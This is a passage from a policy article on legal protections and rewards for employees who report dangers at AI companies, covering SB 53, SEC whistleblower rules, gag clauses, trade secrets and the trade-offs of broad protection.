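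| In the UK | Protected if the regulator is on an official list and the claim seems substantially true | Protected only if reasonable, usually after trying another channel |
| For the US government | Protected | Protected, unless the information is classified or a statute bars its release |

Under Grassley's bill, the second Californian engineer could safely report the danger to a federal official, but neither engineer could count on protection for the press interview. The lack of protection for speaking to the press matters because more than 80% of the well-known whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied eventually went outside their organizations, although many went to officials.

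A company that wrongly punishes the engineer faces a state fine of up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's stricter duties begin, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. If the engineer is willing to sue, a judge can order the company to take them back while the case continues, and a successful lawsuit would cost the company far more than the fine.

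### Rewards and the rule against gagging

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays people whose reports of securities law violations lead to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The largest award so far seems to be $279 million, in 2023.

A reward can offset what an insider stands to lose. Suppose an AI researcher faces an expected loss of about $333,000 from reporting, as in the earlier example of unvested shares. If the researcher sees a 5% chance that the report leads to a $20 million penalty, and would receive 10% to 30% of it, the expected reward is $100,000 to $300,000, or about 30% to 90% of the loss. But a lawful danger produces no penalty, and therefore no reward. The same system for AI would pay researchers for reporting that a company lied about a test, but not for reporting that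 a truthful company was about to do something reckless but legal.

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, also deals directly with gag clauses. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations to get permission before discussing those investigations. The SEC had no evidence that the form had stopped anyone from contacting it. This approach suits clauses that no court would uphold, because the SEC can penalize an employer for writing the clause without a frightened employee having to challenge it.

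The SEC's whistleblower rule applies to private companies too. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from going to federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. But the rule protects only contact with the SEC about securities law, so it wouldn't cover a general warning about extinction. An engineer could use it to report that a company had misled investors about a model's dangers, and this use becomes more relevant as AI companies sell shares to the public.

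### The case against broad protection

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. An engineer who wants to prove that a model can help design a pathogen might publish the model's answer as evidence. A leaked description of a security flaw could help a foreign government steal the model. Reporters can leave out the most dangerous details, but they may not know which ones those are.

Federal law lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore risks a trade secrets claim as well as dismissal. Extending this immunity to reports of serious dangers should do companies little harm, because it would not let anyone publish the secrets. Protecting disclosures to the press is harder to justify in general. The EU's approach, which usually requires people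 to report to an authority first, seems a reasonable compromise, although waiting three months for the authority to act is far too long when a launch is a week away.

Broad protection would also bring false alarms. Suppose one launch in 100 is truly dangerous, and each company has 100 safety staff. Half of them report a dangerous launch, and 2% report a safe one. Over 100 launches, a regulator would receive

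50 correct reports and 99 × 2 = 198 mistaken ones

so about 80% of the reports would be wrong. But the dangerous launch would produce 50 reports and a typical safe one only two, so a regulator who counted reports for each launch could easily tell them apart. This works less well if staff copy each other's worries, or if fear keeps most of them quiet. It also requires a regulator with the expertise to investigate, and LawAI thinks California's agencies still need to build it.

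Some employees may abuse the protection. A person who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety report first, and the company would then have to justify the dismissal to a high standard. Requiring the employee to have a reasonable belief in the danger would stop the most obvious abuses, though a company might still keep a bad employee to avoid a lawsuit.

Managers could also respond to these protections by telling their staff less. If any engineer may lawfully report a test result, a cautious company will show it to fewer engineers, and fewer people will be able to notice that it is alarming. Nobody seems to have measured this effect at AI companies. Legislators could reduce it by requiring companies to share safety results with a minimum number of staff, or with an outside evaluator who has the same right to report.
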